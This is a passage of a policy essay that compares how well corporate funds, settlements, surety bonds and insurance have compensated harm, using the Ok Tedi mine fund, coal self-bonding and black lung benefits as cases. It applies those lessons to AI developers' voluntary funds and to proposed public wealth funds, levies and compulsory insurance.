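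Ok Tedi made large profits and did severe environmental damage. A landslide wrecked its planned waste dam in 1984, and the mine then discharged its waste into the local rivers. Landowners sued BHP in Australia and settled in 1996, then sued again in 2000, alleging that the company had broken the settlement. Late that year BHP told the government it wanted to close the mine early. The government accepted that continued mining would do more damage, but it wanted the tax revenue and the jobs.

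The Singapore High Court's *Independent State of Papua New Guinea v PNG Sustainable Development Program Ltd* (2019) describes the compromise. BHP would give its shares to a new company, PNG Sustainable Development Program, which would spend the income on development. In return, the state released BHP from liability for the mine, agreed to indemnify it, promised not to prosecute it, and put these protections into law. Most local clans or landowning groups also signed agreements releasing BHP, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BHP lawsuit re Papua New Guinea*.

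The gift may have cost BHP very little. A company that intends to close a mine expects no more dividends from it, and closing Ok Tedi would have left BHP facing claims and clean-up costs. By giving up its shares, which were worth a lot to a less worried owner, BHP got rid of a liability that could have lasted for decades. It might have found a buyer for the shares, but a buyer could not have given it the state's protection.

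BHP did not want to hand the shares to the government because of concerns about corruption and weak administration, according to London Mining Network's *The Ok Tedi mine in PNG*. BHP and the state set up the fund in Singapore, partly for its strong rules on corporate governance. BHP chose three of the six directors, and three state agencies chose one each. The Program Rules governed how the fund could use its income. Either BHP or the state could veto changes to those rules and go to court to enforce them.

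### Dividends from a polluting mine

The Program Rules required the fund to save two-thirds of its income for the years after the mine closed. The fund could spend the rest on current projects, one-third of it in Western Province, where the mine is, and two-thirds in other parts of the country. Out of $90 million in dividends, the fund would save $60 million, spend $10 million in the province that had suffered the damage, and spend $20 million elsewhere.

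Saving so much made sense because a mine eventually runs out. But it also meant that villagers living beside the polluted river, who had lost their fishing grounds, received about 11 cents of each dollar while the pollution continued. People elsewhere in the country had a fair claim to some of the mine's wealth, but they had not suffered that loss.

The fund also had a financial interest in more mining. After another shareholder left, its stake rose to 63%, enough to press for a shutdown or for expensive waste controls. Either would have reduced the dividends that paid for its projects. The directors were therefore judging the mine while depending on its income, though they could reasonably believe that clinics and savings did more good than closure. States that receive the profits of Purdue's successor face the same conflict of interest.

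### The takeover and the fight for control

After the 2012 election, Prime Minister Peter O'Neill's government began investigating whether the fund was helping the people of Papua New Guinea. It also objected that BHP, a foreign company, still had a role in the fund. In October 2012 the directors changed the fund's constitution so that the directors BHP had chosen would pick their own successors. The same month, Mekere Morauta, who had been prime minister when the state made the original deal, became chairman.

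Talks about the state buying the mine shares failed. On September 19, 2013, parliament cancelled all the fund's shares in the mine and issued the same number to the state. The prime minister could decide whether to pay any compensation. The legislation also lifted the immunity from environmental claims that BHP had obtained in 2001 as part of the deal that gave the fund its shares.

The fund responded by removing the state's right to choose directors. The state tried to install its own managers, and the dispute went to court in Singapore. The fund separately sought international arbitration over the shares, but the tribunal ruled in 2015 that it had no jurisdiction.

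The state argued that the fund's directors should not be able to escape public oversight, because an elected government was the proper guardian of its people's interests. It said that BHP, the state and the fund had agreed, partly by word of mouth, that nobody could remove the state's role without its consent. The fund replied that expert lawyers had put the whole deal in written contracts, and that its founders had always meant it to become a self-governing institution like the Ford Foundation.

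In 2019 the High Court ruled for the fund, which kept assets worth US$1.4 billion, according to Business Advantage PNG's *Papua New Guinea state loses US$1.4 billion PNGSDP legal battle*. Loop PNG reported that the state's appeal failed, though its attorney general pointed out that the judges had found some intuitive appeal in the state's case.

The affected communities then sued the fund themselves, claiming it owed them a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act in their interests. In 2022 Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld a decision to strike out the claim, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Court of Appeal finds that company set up to promote sustainable development*.

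| Party | Directors it could choose in 2002 | Directors it could choose after March 2014 | Could it enforce the spending rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BHP | Three of six | None | Yes |
| The state | Three of six | None | Yes |
| Affected communities | None | None | The fund owed them no fiduciary duty |

The fund became independent of the company that created it, as critics of corporate foundations usually want, and also of the voters and villagers it was supposed to help. An elected government could still enforce the spending rules, but no one outside the fund could replace a director who followed the rules and spent the money badly.

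Papua New Guinea's parliament was able to cancel the fund's shares because they were in a Papua New Guinean company. The fund kept its accumulated dividends because they belonged to a company in Singapore. Without these reserves outside the mine, the takeover would have left it with almost nothing.

### Coal companies that guaranteed their own clean-up

American coal mining is a much larger test of whether a company's own promise is enough. Since 1977, federal law has required operators to restore the land they mine. Before they start, they must provide a financial guarantee large enough for a regulator to finish the restoration if they don't.

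Most operators buy a surety bond, in which another company promises to pay if the operator defaults. Others hand over collateral such as cash or a bank's letter of credit. But the law lets states accept a "self-bond", the operator's own promise to pay. In 2017 regulators held about $10.2 billion of guarantees, including $7.8 billion in surety bonds, $1.2 billion in collateral and $1.2 billion in self-bonds, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018).

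To self-bond, an operator needs a record of solvency and must meet one of three financial tests, such as a credit rating of A or a net worth of at least $10 million. Its self-bonds cannot exceed a quarter of its tangible net worth in the United States. A company worth $1 billion could therefore self-bond up to $250 million. If it did so and its net worth then fell to $400 million, its limit would fall to $100 million, and it would have to find $150 million of outside security just as lenders were becoming nervous.

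Regulators often couldn't tell whether a company met the tests. They relied on past accounts, might not know about the company's self-bonds in other states, and could not demand information about its parent company's finances. A healthy subsidiary could qualify even if its parent was about to drain the subsidiary's assets.

Three of the largest American coal companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016 with about $2 billion of self-bonds between them. One of them, Alpha Natural Resources, had a $411 million self-bond in Wyoming. In 2015 the state ruled that Alpha no longer qualified to self-bond and ordered it to replace the bond, but Alpha entered bankruptcy first. Wyoming could have shut Alpha's mines, but it decided the company was more likely to restore the land if it kept earning money. It accepted a priority claim of $61 million, about 15% of the original bond, while Alpha reorganised.

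Alpha replaced the self-bond about 17 months after the state's order. By October 2017 the three companies had replaced their self-bonds with other security, or the government expected them to. The public avoided the loss that critics had feared, which supports the regulators' decision to be patient. But the regulators had no good alternative, because closing the mines would have destroyed the income the companies needed to keep their clean-up promises. If coal prices had fallen further, Wyoming might have recovered little more than its priority claim.

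The rules have hardly changed since. In 2016 the federal mining regulator advised states to stop accepting new self-bonds, but it withdrew the advice the next year. GAO recommended that Congress abolish self-bonding, as the Bureau of Land Management had done in 2001 for metal mines on federal land, but as of February 2026 Congress had not acted. States can still refuse self-bonds, and Virginia has stopped accepting new ones.

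### Black lung and the public trust fund

By law, coal companies also owe monthly payments and medical care to miners whom coal dust has totally disabled. Black lung, an incurable disease, contributed to roughly 75,000 deaths from 1970 to 2016, according to GAO's *Black Lung Benefits Program* (2026). If a miner worked in coal for at least ten years, the law presumes that the work caused the disease unless someone proves otherwise.

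A miner's former employer or its insurer normally pays black lung benefits. If no employer can be found liable, or the liable one doesn't pay, for instance because it is bankrupt, the federal Black Lung Disability Trust Fund pays instead. The fund also pays while an employer appeals, so miners don't have to wait for the outcome. Forty percent of approved claims are appealed, generally by the employer.

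Operators can insure these liabilities or, with the Labor Department's permission, cover them from their own funds. For years the department asked self-insured companies for very little security. It did not estimate their future liabilities when setting the amount, and it did not regularly check whether the amount was still enough. GAO's *Black Lung Benefits Program* (2020) shows what happened when three of them failed:

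| Company | Collateral at bankruptcy | Estimated liability passed to the trust fund | Collateral as a share of liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Natural Resources | $12 million | $494 million | 2.4% |
| James River Coal | $0.4 million | $141 million | 0.3% |
| Patriot Coal | $15 million | $230 million | 6.5% |
| Total | $27.4 million | $865 million | 3.2% |

The department first estimated the transferred liability at no more than $325 million. Within months its estimate rose to $865 million, partly because medical costs and the share of successful claims had increased. Any fixed reserve for a disease that develops slowly could prove too small for similar reasons.

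The 3,322 people affected kept their right to benefits, but the cost moved to other coal companies and taxpayers. The trust fund gets most of its own income from a tax of $1.10 per ton on coal from underground mines and $0.55 per ton on coal from surface mines. Because Americans burn less coal than they used to, the tax brings in less while old claims continue. Congress wrote off $6.4 billion of the fund's debt in 2008, but the fund later borrowed again.

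The US Department of Labor expects the fund to spend about $115 million on benefits and $291 million on interest in fiscal year 2027, according to its *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*. It expects the fund's income to cover administration but only 44% of the benefits. The Treasury will lend the fund the rest, including the money for interest on earlier loans.

A federal rule that took effect in January 2025 required self-insured operators to post security for 100% of their estimated black lung liability. *DOL Ignoring Biden's Black Lung Benefits Rule, Democrats Say* (Bloomberg Government, December 2025) reported that congressional Democrats believed the US Department of Labor was not enforcing the rule. The department proposed a replacement on July 30, 2026, in *Black Lung Benefits Act* (2026). Comments closed in September, and the department does not appear to have issued a final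 rule by early December.

Under the proposal, the security a company must post would depend on its financial score. The strongest companies could post as little as 10% of what they owe, and operators would have up to three years to post security instead of one, according to Appalachian Citizens' Law Center's *Advocates Urge Labor Department to Reject Rollback of Black Lung Self Insurance* (2026). The centre, which represents miners, objects that the government would have to demand more security from a company as its finances worsened, when it could least afford to pay.

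A sliding scale has some merit because financially strong companies fail less often and full security ties up money they could use elsewhere. Even the 10% minimum would have produced about $87 million from the three bankrupt companies, three times the security they had posted. The public would still have had to cover about $778 million in clean-up costs.

### What outside security changes

Suppose a coal company that owes $100 million of clean-up work goes bankrupt, and its ordinary creditors receive ten cents on the dollar. If the company has given only its own promise, the regulator might collect $10 million. If it has a surety bond for the full amount, the surety owes $100 million whatever the other creditors receive.

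| Security | Who pays if the company fails | Cost to the company beforehand | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own promise | The regulator claims alongside other creditors | Almost nothing | There may be little left to collect |
| Surety bond | The surety company | A regular fee, sometimes collateral | The surety fails, or the bond is too small |
| Cash or government bonds | The regulator already holds the money | Money tied up for years | The deposit is too small |
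| Insurance | The insurer | A premium | The policy excludes the harm, or the insurer disputes the claim |

Outside security also puts a price on risk before anyone is harmed. If a surety charges 2% a year, a $100 million bond costs the company $2 million annually. A worried surety can raise the fee, demand collateral or refuse to issue the next bond, and the regulator can treat any of these as a warning. Under self-bonding, the company saves the $2 million and the public bears the risk without being paid for it. As with insurance in Shavell's analysis, the fee encourages care only if the surety can see how carefully the company operates.

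Sureties can fail too. A long fall in the price of coal could bankrupt many operators at once and leave the same few sureties owing money on all the bankrupt operators' mines. GAO found that regulators sometimes struggled to judge whether a surety was financially sound.

A guarantee can also be too small even if the guarantor pays in full. Coal operators forfeited more than 450 guarantees between July 2007 and June 2016. The money covered the required work in about 52% of cases and fell short in 22%, and regulators did not yet know whether it would be enough in the rest. Water pollution is especially hard to cover. Regulators are not allowed to approve a coal mine if they expect it to cause long-term pollution, so the original guarantee includes no money for treating it. If polluted water appears 20 years later, the regulator has to ask for more money from a company whose mine may be nearly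 exhausted.

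## How the funds compare, and what public control would change

Coal operators must arrange a guarantee before they start digging, but no law requires AI developers to arrange one before they release a model. The strength of an AI fund therefore depends mostly on what the company chose to promise. The table compares the AI funds with the older remedies. Its figures for harm covered use a different measure in almost every row, so they show rough scale but can't be used to rank the cases.

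| Case | Can the payer withdraw? | Who controls the spending? | Share of the harm covered | Documented influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's profit cap | Yes, and OpenAI dropped it | OpenAI's nonprofit | None | The board that gave up the cap also governed the business |
| OpenAI Foundation | Not the shares, but no rule sets a minimum payout | A board that shares nine of its eleven directors with OpenAI | 0.07 if $1 billion went to 500,000 displaced workers | No proven case |
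| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Yes | Anthropic's board | Nothing guaranteed; 0.23 for the same workers at a 5% payout | None, and no known grants |
| Worker programmes | Yes, apart from signed grants | Mostly the funders | 0.15 for 100,000 workers over three years | None so far |
| AI safety and newsroom grants | Yes, after the current round | Companies, intermediaries and, in one case, the UK government | Nobody can measure it | Topics match company priorities; no altered findings shown |
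| Authors' settlement | No | A court | About $3,000 for each eligible book | None |
| Council for Tobacco Research | Yes | The companies, partly through their lawyers | None | Lawyers chose research to help in court |
| 1998 tobacco settlement | No, but payments fall with sales | State legislatures | 0.22 of recommended prevention spending | States gained a reason to protect the payers' market share |
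| American Legacy Foundation | In part, because the largest payments depended on market share | Directors the companies did not choose | Credited with 22% of a three-year fall in youth smoking | Threats to stop paying, then a lawsuit |
| Tobacco growers' trust | Yes, once Congress made the companies pay growers | State bodies, by formula | About half the promised sum | None found |
| Foundation for a Smoke-Free World | Yes, with the foundation's consent | A foundation the company helped design | None for smokers | Research stayed in the company's preferred field |
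| Purdue and Sackler gifts | Yes | The recipients | Almost none | Tufts staff passed over a critical book |
| Opioid settlements | Only through bankruptcy | State and local governments | 0.11 of health care costs; 0.004 of all costs | Little by the payers |
| Purdue victims' payments | No, though the Sacklers have 15 years to pay | A trust under a court's supervision | At most about $16,000 a person | None found |
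| Renova Foundation | No, because Vale and BHP backed Samarco | Mostly the companies' appointees | Disputed | A lawyer threatened protesters' payments |
| Ok Tedi development fund | No | Directors who choose their own successors | A ninth of income for the damaged province | BHP gained legal protection in return |
| Coal self-bonds | Only through bankruptcy | Regulators | 15% secured in Alpha's case, before it replaced the bond | Regulators needed the mines to stay open |
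| Black lung benefits | In practice, through bankruptcy | The US government | Three failed companies had secured 3.2% | None found |

### Which features went with better results

Companies usually kept paying when an outside party could sue them. Philip Morris, RJ Reynolds and Lorillard each threatened their payments to the American Legacy Foundation, but all three kept paying while dozens of attorneys general could sue. OpenAI ended its profit cap and Philip Morris International more than halved its yearly grants, and in each case the nonprofit that stood to lose the money consented.

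Part of this pattern is a selection effect, because companies sign binding agreements when plaintiffs have strong evidence. A binding agreement may just be a sign of a strong case. But the payments to Legacy allow a comparison within one agreement. The companies made the scheduled payments despite their complaints, while the $300 million a year that depended on their market share stopped almost as soon as the condition allowed.

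Independent directors also made a difference. Legacy's board ran advertisements that attacked its funders, while Philip Morris's own youth campaign did not. The Ok Tedi fund is the counterexample, because its directors became independent of everyone, not just BHP, and villagers beside the polluted river couldn't replace them or sue them for breach of duty.

Victims' rights helped them only when they could prove their claims. Authors could rely on lists of the files Anthropic had downloaded. Tens of thousands of Purdue's victims lost their claims because they lacked old pharmacy records. Black lung law avoids this problem by presuming that mining caused a long-serving miner's disabling lung disease. A scheme for chatbot users could similarly accept a family's account of a conversation if the company has deleted the log.

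The feature AI funds most clearly lack is outside security. The miners whose employers had posted security for 3.2% of what they owed got their benefits only because a public fund paid them.

### What public control did not fix

Once a court or legislature controls the money, the company can't take it back, but politicians can spend it on something else, as states did with most of their tobacco revenue. The opioid settlements did better by requiring that the money go to remediation, but Washington, D.C., plans to get round that rule by using it to pay an existing Medicaid bill. Papua New Guinea's parliament cancelled the development fund's shares.

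Earmarks are therefore necessary but easy to evade. A public AI fund would also need a baseline rule, such as giving a state money for retraining only if its own retraining budget doesn't fall. Legislators would dislike the rule in a recession, when they most want to cut that budget.

Governments can also become too protective of a company that pays them, as happened with the tobacco settlement and might happen with Knoa's surplus. Proposals for the government to own AI shares raise the same concern.

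### Where the comparison breaks down

Most of the money in the older funds came after proven harm and years of litigation. Victims had died, documents had come out, and a judge could put pressure on both sides. AI companies are offering money before most of the harm they predict has happened. This could be an advantage, since early money can pay for prevention, but nobody can yet say who the victims will be or what they will lose. Coal guarantees are the better precedent, because regulators set the amount before the damage occurs.

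Job loss is also a different kind of wrong from smokers' lung cancer, because customers benefit by paying less for translation. In the nearest precedent, the tobacco quota buyout of 2004, Congress decided that growers deserved help and charged manufacturers for it without first finding that anyone had wronged the growers.

AI companies are also more candid than tobacco companies were, but that may not last. Chakravorti noticed that Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that the company's statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". Honesty can therefore hurt an AI company in court, and its lawyers may eventually persuade it to say less.

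### Wrong-way risk in the two share endowments

The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's fund each hold almost all their wealth in one company's shares. The next table values the Foundation's stake at about $190 billion, an estimate for March 2026, and Anthropic's fund at $70.3 billion, its value at the offer price. In the job-loss scenario, a million displaced workers lose $30,000 each, and each fund spends 5% of its assets in the year. In the accident scenario, an accident causes $40 billion of damage and cuts the responsible company's share price by 80%. That company's fund then sells everything.

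| Event | OpenAI Foundation can pay | Ratio | Anthropic's fund can pay | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job losses, shares double | $19 billion | 0.63 | $7.0 billion | 0.23 |
| Job losses, shares halve | $4.8 billion | 0.16 | $1.8 billion | 0.06 |
| Accident | $38 billion | 0.95 | $14.1 billion | 0.35 |
| Accident, after selling a quarter of the shares beforehand | $76 billion | 1.9 | $28.1 billion | 0.70 |

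The funds would have four times as much money for a million workers who lost their jobs if developers profited from automation as they would if competition made AI cheap. Neither fund can insure against cheap AI by holding its own company's shares for longer.

For accidents, the ratios are too optimistic, because nobody could quickly sell $38 billion of shares in a company in crisis without pushing the price down further. Creditors are also paid before shareholders. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion, about six times the $131 billion it had on hand before its share sale. If a disaster destroyed the company's revenue, suppliers would claim much of what was left.

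Selling early helps the OpenAI Foundation more than it helps Anthropic's fund, because the Foundation is a separate charity and OpenAI's creditors generally couldn't reach cash the Foundation had already raised.

### Taxes and income support

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reserved new taxes for the worst case. His June essay starts with better data and incentives to keep people in work, and turns to long-term income support only if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour.

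Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework ties similar measures to the unemployment rate. At about 5%, the government would offer wage insurance and open investment accounts for Americans, which could hold shares in AI companies. At about 10%, it would extend unemployment insurance and make monthly payments to people who have exhausted it. Those payments would also go to people who have searched for a first job without finding one. None of the companies' own programmes covers everyone in that group who qualifies. If unemployment rose above its historical peaks, the options would include basic income, a higher capital gains tax, and levies on AI use measured by revenue, computing power or tokens (the pieces of text that models process).

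The economic argument for new taxes is that governments tax wages more heavily than profits. Suppose an employer replaces a $60,000 salary taxed at 25% with software that adds $60,000 to profits taxed at 15%. The government loses $6,000 a year in tax and also has to support the unemployed worker.

Each tax has a weakness. A levy on tokens would raise the price of useful work, such as a clinic's translations, and customers could avoid the levy by running free models on their own machines. A tax on developers' profits would raise little while they reinvest everything in computing. Capital gains taxes reach shareholders of both employers and developers, but only when those shareholders sell.

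A levy could also raise too little. If developers earned $150 billion between them, a 10% levy would raise $15 billion, half of what a million displaced workers lose in the example above.

Anthropic's offer is also least definite for the worst scenario, where it would cost the most. The company wrote that it was "ready and willing to pay our fair share", but "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for that scenario. The unemployment trigger may also be met late, because graduates who give up looking for work do not count as unemployed. Anthropic recommended watching labour force participation and wages too, but set no thresholds for them.

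### A public wealth fund

OpenAI proposed a fund that would give "every citizen", including people without investments, a share in AI's growth, according to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's paper also recommended higher capital gains taxes for top earners and corporate taxes on AI earnings.

In early June 2026, Sam Altman asked to meet Senator Bernie Sanders, who had just announced a plan for a 50% public stake in the big AI companies. Altman said he wanted the public to have equity but couldn't support 50%, according to *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026). Sanders introduced his bill on June 18. Two weeks later, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that Altman was suggesting a 5% stake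 from each of the leading companies.

Sen. Bernie Sanders' bill would impose a one-time tax, payable in shares, on companies with more than $200 million of gross receipts from AI, according to The Trusted Professional, an accountants' publication. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the senator's office, describes a seven-member commission that would vote the shares and could block harmful decisions. The president would nominate its members from names supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Paying out 5% of the fund each year would come to $350 billion, or just over $1,000 for each American.

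That sum is more than enough to replace half the pay of 9.7 million displaced workers, but the bill would not initially direct it to them. A translator who lost $30,000 would get the same $1,000 as her former boss. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reported that money under the plan is also meant for housing and other public needs.

A 5% fund covering the same companies would be a tenth of the size. It would hold $700 billion and could pay out $35 billion a year, which is about $100 per American, or $30,000 each for nearly 1.2 million displaced workers. A public fund of this size aimed at the people AI has harmed could therefore do more for them than one ten times the size that pays everybody.

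A public fund would hold many companies' shares, so it would not matter which developer's model replaced a worker. The fund would still lose value if AI became cheap or if one accident frightened investors away from the whole industry. An 80% fall in share prices would cut a $1,000 dividend to $200, and people who had come to depend on it would bear that loss. Sanders's office argued that the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government. The government would indeed have paid nothing for the shares, but that would not protect the dividend.

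Critics worry more about the government's incentives. In *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, Kimball (2026) argued that officials would gain a reason to make sure the companies never fail. In *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, Abdullahi (2026) raised a similar conflict over regulation. The tobacco states show that the worry is realistic. An agency that delayed an unsafe model could reduce its own government's dividend.

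Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, replied that critics overlook the "civic dividends" of public ownership. A government with voting shares can also demand things that a regulator without them cannot. Whether it would do so depends on who appoints the commission. Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, warned that such a fund would require many hard choices. One compromise is to give the fund non-voting shares and leave safety to a separate regulator. That reduces the direct conflict, though Congress would still notice when the dividends fell.

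### Compulsory insurance and industry levies

Taxes and wealth funds are suited to remedying job losses. For accidents, a government could require developers to carry liability insurance, so that victims could collect even if the developer went bankrupt. Shavell's warning about insurers who can't observe their customers' care applies here too.

The main objection is that insurers have limited capacity. If the government demanded full cover, perhaps no developer could buy it. A low requirement would be easier to meet but would leave the worst accidents uninsured.

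The American system for insuring nuclear reactors offers a compromise. Under the Price-Anderson Act, reactor owners must buy private insurance and also contribute to a shared pool if an accident costs more than the insurance covers. If five AI developers each owed such a pool up to $20 billion, victims could receive up to $100 billion on top of the insurance, and each developer would have a reason to care about its rivals' safety. But careful companies would pay for careless ones, and an accident might damage the finances of all five just when they had to pay. The Act also caps the industry's liability, which protects companies from the largest losses.

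A levy collected in advance avoids that timing problem. The shrinking revenue from the coal tax that funds black lung benefits shows the danger of tying a levy to one measure of output. Revenue from an AI levy could instead grow much faster than accidents do, so the levy would need a target fund size and a rule for lowering the rate.

### Do voluntary funds speed up legislation or delay it?

The companies' support for public measures could be sincere, strategic or both. Zuckerman suggested in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that Anthropic and OpenAI may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle for profits. The last motive fits Anthropic poorly, because Mowshowitz reported that it had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Insurance against regulation is more plausible. Trump, who wants the companies to give something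 back to the public, told reporters that doing so would make AI "very popular", according to Huamani.

A company also has a commercial reason to want a law. If it pays voluntarily, it has higher costs than rivals that don't, and a tax on everyone removes that disadvantage. Anthropic made this argument about layoffs, writing that "any firm that slows down alone simply cedes the market". It said it would support rules on the pace of displacement if unemployment reached about 10%, but did not propose such rules for now.

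The older cases give mixed evidence on whether voluntary remedies delay government action. The tobacco industry's research council is the clearest example of one that did, but the growers' trust didn't stop Congress from passing a larger buyout five years later. No study appears to have measured the effect for AI. By early December 2026 Congress had not enacted any of the taxes or funds described here, but it is often slow, so this is poor evidence that the companies' promises caused the delay.

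The details of a programme probably matter more than its existence. Legislators can copy a wage insurance trial that publishes its results on a fixed date, but a research fund with no deadline gives them a reason to wait. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) received more than 400 responses, and the company was then choosing grant recipients. This may produce useful proposals, but the writers know that OpenAI will be paying them. A better sign of the companies' intentions will be whether their lobbyists support a specific tax bill once one has a chance of passing.

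### Changes that would make the existing funds more credible

Letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust appoint the managers of Anthropic's fund would still leave the shares inside the company. Anthropic could go further and transfer them to an independent trust so that it could no longer cancel them. A smaller drawback for Anthropic is that the new trust might have a say in company elections, because the prospectus provides that nonvoting shares generally become voting shares when an unaffiliated party receives them. The founders could still outvote the trust.

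Both funds could adopt a minimum payout of 5% a year. For Anthropic, that would dilute other shareholders by roughly 0.23% annually. The OpenAI Foundation's sales would cost the company no cash but would put steady downward pressure on its share price. Both funds could sell shares on a published schedule and keep part of the proceeds in government bonds to pay for accidents. If the shares then rose tenfold, the funds would have less money to help people than if they had kept them.

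The Foundation could also separate its board from OpenAI's. If four of the nine shared directors gave up their company seats, six of the Foundation's eleven directors would have no seat on OpenAI's board. OpenAI would be much less sure that the Foundation would agree with it, and the Foundation would lose some inside knowledge of the company. Former company directors are not very independent, so ideally newcomers would replace the four over time.

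For accidents, a developer could post a forfeitable deposit, as Williamson's idea of hostages suggests. A $10 billion deposit of government bonds would take less than 8% of the cash Anthropic had before its share sale. The bonds would keep paying interest, so if the company could earn five percentage points more by investing the money in its business, the deposit would cost it $500 million a year. The deposit would cover only a small part of the damage from a catastrophe.

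OpenAI could let injured users claim compensation without suing. Paying 200 families $2 million each would cost $400 million, more than the $300 million of insurance it reportedly bought. The larger drawback may be that lawyers in other cases would use the scheme's criteria to argue that OpenAI knew about the danger. A term stating that payment is not an admission of fault would reduce that risk. Families should be able to refuse the offer and go to court.

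Companies that pay for research on workers and safety could let an outside panel choose the projects and give it several years of money in advance. They would no longer be able to reward friendly researchers or stop paying after bad publicity. A promise not to cut worker funds if Congress taxes the industry would prevent a repeat of what happened with the growers' trust, but the companies might pay twice for the same workers.

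Disclosure is the change that requires the least cash. Chakravorti's proposed second prospectus, a "Public Risk Statement", would include who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it. Chakravorti and Oxfam's register of AI harms has 103 entries and could serve as a starting list. Each company could also publish its grants, its refusals and the number of people it has helped in the statement. Preparing it might cost a few million dollars a year, plus any money plaintiffs win by citing it in lawsuits.
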